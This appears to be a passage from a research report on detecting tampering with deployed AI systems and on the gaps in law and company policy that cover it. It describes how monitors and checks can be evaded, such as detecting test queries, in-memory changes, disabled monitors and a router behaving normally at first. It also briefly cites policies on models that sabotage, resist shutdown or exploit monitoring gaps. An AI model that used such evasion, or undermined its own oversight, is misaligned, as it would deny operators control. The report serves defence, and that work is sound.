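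Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to request these proofs, because an intruder can alter entries that nobody will check without being detected. Auditors also need to compare the roots they receive, since a dishonest server could show each of them a different log.

A Merkle tree can't show that a compromised gateway discarded a conversation or logged a false version of it, because the tree covers only what the gateway wrote to the log. A separate count of requests could show that a conversation is missing. Entries from before the break-in remain protected as long as a root stored outside the system covers them, which could help investigators work out when the false records began.

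### Remote attestation

All these checks run on computers that an intruder might control. Remote attestation moves part of the job into hardware. A protected component calculates hashes of the software as it loads and signs them with a key that the software can't read. Another computer then compares the signed hashes with a list of approved ones. The bank could refuse to send customer data or model keys to a server that loaded unapproved software.

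An approved version of vLLM could still have a remote code execution flaw, and it would produce the report the bank expects. If an intruder exploited the flaw after startup and changed the program only in memory, a report based on the startup hashes would still look correct.

The bank also needs a complete list of the right hashes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that current checks focus on the model file and neglect the rest of the environment it runs in. The hardware also has to resist tampering. Crosby and Wallach note that schemes based on trusted hardware depend on protecting it from someone with full physical access. On a rented server, the provider's staff have that access.

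### Running the answer again

None of the checks so far covers the response a customer receives. An operator can check a response directly by running the same request on a trusted copy of the model, but even servers that haven't been tampered with often give different responses. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests, even with deliberate randomness switched off, because small rounding differences had built up.

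Their method accepts small differences and looks for large ones. The server and the verifier start from the same random seed. For each possible next token *i*, both calculate a score:

*z*(*i*) = *l*(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*)

Here *l* is the model's score for the token, *g* is a random number from the shared seed, and *T* controls how much randomness to add. The server outputs the token with the highest *z*. The verifier then measures how far the server's token scores below the verifier's own top choice. The gap is zero if the two agree, as they did for more than 98% of tokens. A wrong model or setting tends to produce larger gaps, which can be detected in the average over many tokens.

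The method could distinguish a model from a heavily compressed copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect. On one model, the method had difficulty telling a slight increase in randomness from the normal differences between two types of graphics processor. The verifier can process finished answers at three to five times the rate at which a model generates them, and it has to check only a sample.

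This approach should also expose answers altered in a gateway, if the verifier uses the approved system prompt and the text that the customer actually received. This is an inference, because Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, bugs and wrong settings, not altered answers. A bank would need the model's weights to run the check, so it could check an open model but not a closed one that it rents. The verifier must also be out of the intruder's reach. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests having separate teams run several verifiers in isolated environments.

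Cryptographic proofs could give a stronger guarantee, but they are far too slow for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. Researchers are trying alternatives that need less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the customer checks only a few randomly chosen paths through the model's calculations. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer recomputes selected parts inside trusted hardware.

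### Repeating the same question

The easiest check, which needs no access to the server, is to ask the live system the same question regularly and look for changes in its answers. Without such checks, quality problems can last a long time. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the model from choosing its most likely words. Nobody identified it for weeks, although it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

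Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the question to the single letter "x" and the answer to one token. Some services report how likely the model thought each of several possible tokens was. These log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers collect a batch before and after a possible change. They take the average log-probability of each token in both batches, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and calculate:

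*S* = average of |*a*₁ − *a*₂| over all the tokens

To see whether *S* is unusually large, the operator can mix the two batches together, split them at random into two new batches, and recalculate *S*, repeating this many times. If few of the random splits give a value as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. In experiments on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods were less reliable with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers. The experiments changed only the weights, so we can only infer that the method would catch an edited system prompt. It also needs log-probabilities, which 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter reported.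 *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need them.

The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months. They found 0.8 to 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at six of the providers. At that rate, a bank that rents one model could investigate every alarm, but most alarms would probably come from routine updates. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a provider's choice of settings or default system prompt can look like a substituted model.

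Fixed questions are much worse at catching occasional changes. Suppose a compromised gateway alters one answer in 1,000 at random. A test sent every hour would get an altered answer about once every 42 days (1,000 ÷ 24), and the bank would have to recognise the problem from that one answer. An attacker can also evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider could detect test questions and answer them with the correct model. The router that behaved normally for its first 50 requests used a similar trick.

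The bank can make this harder by varying its questions and sending them through its website, as a customer would. This also tests the application and the gateway, which questions sent straight to the inference server would bypass. If the behaviour changes while every file and prompt still matches, investigators can concentrate on the gateway, the serving software and the server's memory.

| Part | Checks that would reveal a change | Changes they could still miss |
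|---|---|---|
| Weights | Signature and exact version, checked just before loading | A model signed with a stolen key, or a change made only in memory |
| Prompts | Comparison of the text reaching the model with the approved version | A harmful instruction that reviewers approved |
| Responses | Running a sample again on a trusted copy, and fixed questions sent as a customer | Rare or targeted changes |
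| Logs | Merkle proofs against a root held elsewhere, and a separate count of requests | False entries written after a break-in |
| Monitors | Comparison of settings, and test messages that should trigger an alert | False input, or an exception for one customer |

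## Do laws, official guidance and company safety policies cover alteration?

Several official texts call for protecting AI models against alteration, and a few also cover configuration settings, logs or monitors. But they rarely mention system prompts by name, company policies focus on theft of model weights, and most of the detailed advice is voluntary. A bank could follow much of this advice closely and still have no plan for an intruder who edits its AI assistant's system prompt.

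### Guidance from the NSA and its partners

On 15 April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on running AI systems developed by someone else. Its partners were CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The advice is for organisations that host such systems themselves, so it would apply to the bank if it ran an open model but not if it rented one.

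NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) treats tampering as a threat in its own right. It advises operators to "prevent unauthorized access or tampering with the AI model", watch its configuration settings for unauthorised changes, and keep log data in storage that nobody can edit. It also advises them to put models, configurations and tests under version control, store hashes in a separate vault, and be ready to restore the last good version.

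The guidance mentions prompts only in connection with prompt injection, though a careful operator would apply all this to system prompts too, since a prompt is a kind of configuration. Its long advice on monitoring doesn't cover an intruder who switches the monitor off. The part about weights is narrower still, because its stated purpose is to make it harder to "exfiltrate the weights", which means copying them out. Among its measures, isolating the storage would also hinder someone trying to replace the weights, but returning as little data as possible to callers would not.

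A second guide, NSA's *AI Data Security* (22 May 2025), deals with alteration more directly but covers only data. It warns that an attacker who can manipulate the data a model learns from can also manipulate the model's logic. It recommends using hashes to detect changes, having whoever makes each revision sign it, and keeping a signed, append-only record so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. The guide covers data used to train, test and operate a model, so an operator could apply the same measures to evaluation questions or to documents the model looks up.

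Neither guide creates a legal duty. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the second guide.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, include securing monitors. The document is chiefly about agents that break their operator's rules without instructions from anyone. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, including those of a deliberately backdoored model. An outsider's alteration would instead be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition, which includes threats to integrity.

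### NIST's unfinished work

NIST is also preparing two sets of more detailed guidelines. One of them, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It would be a voluntary supplement to existing frameworks. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. At that point NIST had not settled whether current practice leaves significant gaps in dealing with the unique characteristics of AI, and it asked reviewers for their views.

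The other project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, to AI through sets of controls called overlays. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* says the overlays will cover components such as training and test data and "model weights and configuration settings", and that protecting integrity is one of their aims. If the final text counts a system prompt as a configuration setting, agencies will have a specific official basis for protecting it.

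That text will take some time to appear. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026. In October it renamed the project, because an executive order had directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that scores loan applications. NIST (2026) proposed covering generative AI next, which is the kind the bank's assistant uses, and then releasing controls for AI developers.

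### Patching deadlines for federal agencies

CISA's patching directive (BOD 26-04, dated 10 June 2026) imposes firm deadlines, but only on US federal civilian agencies. It does not distinguish between theft and alteration. ExecutiveGov reports that it revokes two earlier directives. According to SecurityWeek, one of those, from 2021, did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines.

Agencies must now rank flaws by whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. If the first three are true and the attack gives total control, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether anyone has already exploited it on that system, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Agencies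 have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these timelines.

The check is the most useful part against alteration, because patching fixes the flaw but leaves a changed prompt or model in place. How much it helps depends on whether investigators examine prompts and models as well as look for malicious programs.

The MLflow flaw that attackers exploited in August shows a limit of the four factors. CISA's rating of "partial" may fairly describe what the flaw does to the tracker itself, but it leaves out the systems that depend on the tracker. In the tracking-server example, credentials stolen through the flaw were enough to replace the bank's approved model.

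Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch. A missing login poses a similar problem because it may have no CVE number and no patch to install. CISA's directive also requires agencies to identify all their publicly exposed systems and confirm their exposed addresses every quarter, which should turn up at least some open AI servers.

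A CISA official told AFCEA, a US association for defence and security professionals, that the agency's powers "only extend to the federal civilian executive branch". The directive may still affect some private companies indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date, and Wiley expects agencies to write the requirements into contracts.

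### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act is the law that addresses alteration most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". This covers an edited prompt, a swapped model and a compromised gateway, because the duty concerns the effect on the system, regardless of which file the intruder changed. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't specifically require that the records be protected from editing.

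High-risk is a legal category with a fixed list of uses. Deciding whether a person gets credit is on the list, but answering questions about failed payments probably isn't, so the bank's assistant may fall outside the category. The EU originally set most high-risk duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

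Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. "Adequate" could include protection against tampering, but the Act does not specify the details.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show they comply. Its security chapter covers unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, but many of its specific measures protect weights the company has not made public. It also mentions sabotage by an AI model.

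Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". The law therefore treats alteration as a separate threat, though only for weights. Its reporting rule is much weaker, because unauthorised modification of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. The authorities might never learn of a change that quietly biased a model's financial advice for a year.

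| Text | Legal force and dates | What it protects against change |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance on deployment | Voluntary, April 2024 | Models, configuration settings, logs |
| NSA guidance on data | Voluntary, May 2025 | Data for training, testing and operation |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary, October 2026 | Monitors, among other things |
| NIST overlays | In preparation | Weights, configuration settings and data, as planned |
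| CISA's patching directive | Binding on US federal civilian agencies, with new timelines due by 7 December 2026 | Nothing specific to AI |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding once the duties apply, with a delay proposed in 2025 | Use, outputs and performance |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Binding since August 2025 | The model and its infrastructure, in general terms |
| California's law | Binding on large developers since January 2026 | Unreleased weights |

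### What the AI companies promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under California's law and its public summary under the EU code. Its stated goal is to maintain the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of its critical assets", which include model weights, training data and customer data. The measures it describes mainly protect unreleased weights, through encryption, approval from several people for access, and detailed logging. Most of these would also make it harder to replace the weights.

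OpenAI's framework doesn't name prompts, logs or monitors as assets, or tampering by outsiders as a threat. The company may still protect them, since it describes its list of measures as incomplete and promises to protect its assets from "compromise", a word broad enough to include alteration. But people outside the company can't use the framework to hold OpenAI to a particular standard for its monitors.

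The framework's safety process is a better basis for dealing with alteration. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning fail. For models under the EU Act, it must update its report if something materially undermines the reasoning. An intruder's change to a model or its safeguards could easily undermine it that much.

Still, OpenAI would have to discover the change first. It has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and a break-in that disables a monitor falls under both, so the two teams would need to share what they find. The framework also covers only severe harm, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and most alterations of an ordinary business assistant would do far less harm than that.

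The security parts of the other two companies' policies have also focused mainly on theft. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its security under its Responsible Scaling Policy to meet a standard that required protection against most attackers' attempts at "stealing model weights". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on the risk of exfiltration and refers to the levels in RAND's report on weight theft. Both companies revise these policies regularly, so the 2025 wording is only a rough guide to their present practice.

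The companies' safety work addresses sabotage, but usually sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic has published assessments of the risk that its models will commit sabotage. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision covers models that interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. OpenAI's second risk tier for loss of control includes models that can "exploit gaps in monitoring systems". The policies thus focus mostly on theft by outsiders and misbehavior by models, and an outsider who makes a well-behaved model misbehave fits neither category well.

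Some safeguards against a misbehaving model would also help against such an outsider. For example, a monitor that the model can't switch off may be harder for an intruder to switch off too. But this side benefit disappears if the intruder has an administrator's account that the model never had.

### Are general security rules enough?

One view is that AI systems need no integrity rules of their own, because both the flaws and their remedies are ordinary. NSA wrote in 2024 that the security requirements for other computer systems "apply to AI systems, too", and advised organisations to make one person responsible for both. SP 800-53 already has general controls for approving configuration changes, detecting unauthorised modification of software and information, and protecting audit records. Since January 2025, EU financial rules have also required banks to protect the integrity of their data.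 If organisations followed all this, intruders would have few opportunities to alter anything, and separate AI rules could add audits and paperwork without fixing another vulnerability.

Supporters of specific duties can reply that general rules protect only what people recognise as important. A security team will probably treat a firewall's settings as configuration, but it may see a system prompt in a database, an entry in a model registry or a table of evaluation results as ordinary data. THE Journal's *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (2025) reports that NIST began the overlays because existing federal standards need adapting to address AI's unique vulnerabilities.

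General rules also tend to cover only restoring the system. After an ordinary break-in, a company closes the flaw, replaces the stolen passwords and reinstalls clean software. After a break-in at an AI gateway or experiment tracker, it should also check whether its safety test results still apply to the system in use, and whether anyone changed those results. The 2024 guidance comes close by recommending thorough testing after a model has been modified and a full evaluation before a new version goes live, but an operator would run those tests only in response to a change it knew about.

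McKinsey's Lilli gives each side some support. General security practice already forbids SQL injection flaws like the one in Lilli, and an AI-specific rule would not have helped the firm's testers find it. But a rule that classed system prompts as critical assets might have led the firm to store them where a search function could not reach them.

The general rules on keeping intruders out are probably sufficient. They are weaker on what counts as a critical part of an AI system and on what to check after a break-in. Fairly short additions to existing rules could fill both gaps. For example, they could require prompts, approved model versions, evaluation results and monitor settings to be listed as protected assets and compared with trusted copies after any intrusion that gave write access.

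NIST may be moving in this direction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, which examined attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunctions. The future work it identifies includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and improving how organisations collect evidence.

### Small operators

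Most of these rules don't apply to the people who run many of the exposed AI servers. A student with an open Ollama server isn't a federal agency or a large AI developer, and probably isn't offering a high-risk system. The same is true of many small companies. General privacy law may require a company to protect its customers' personal data, but that is a poor substitute for a duty covering what its model tells them. Marr found that some exposed servers belong to organisations in government and finance, which have stricter duties.

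Voluntary guidance is unlikely to fill the gap. The NSA's ten-page advice from 2024 is most applicable to organisations in "high-threat, high-value environments", and someone who hasn't noticed that a server is open to the internet probably hasn't read it. Legal duties would be hard to enforce against hobbyists, whom researchers often can't identify, and hard to justify when nobody else relies on the server.

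The developers of the software have more influence over these operators than regulators do. Ray's move to a login by default, for example, protects even operators who have never heard of CISA. The 2024 guidance advises operators to prefer products that are "secure by design", but leaves each developer to decide whether to turn on a login by default.
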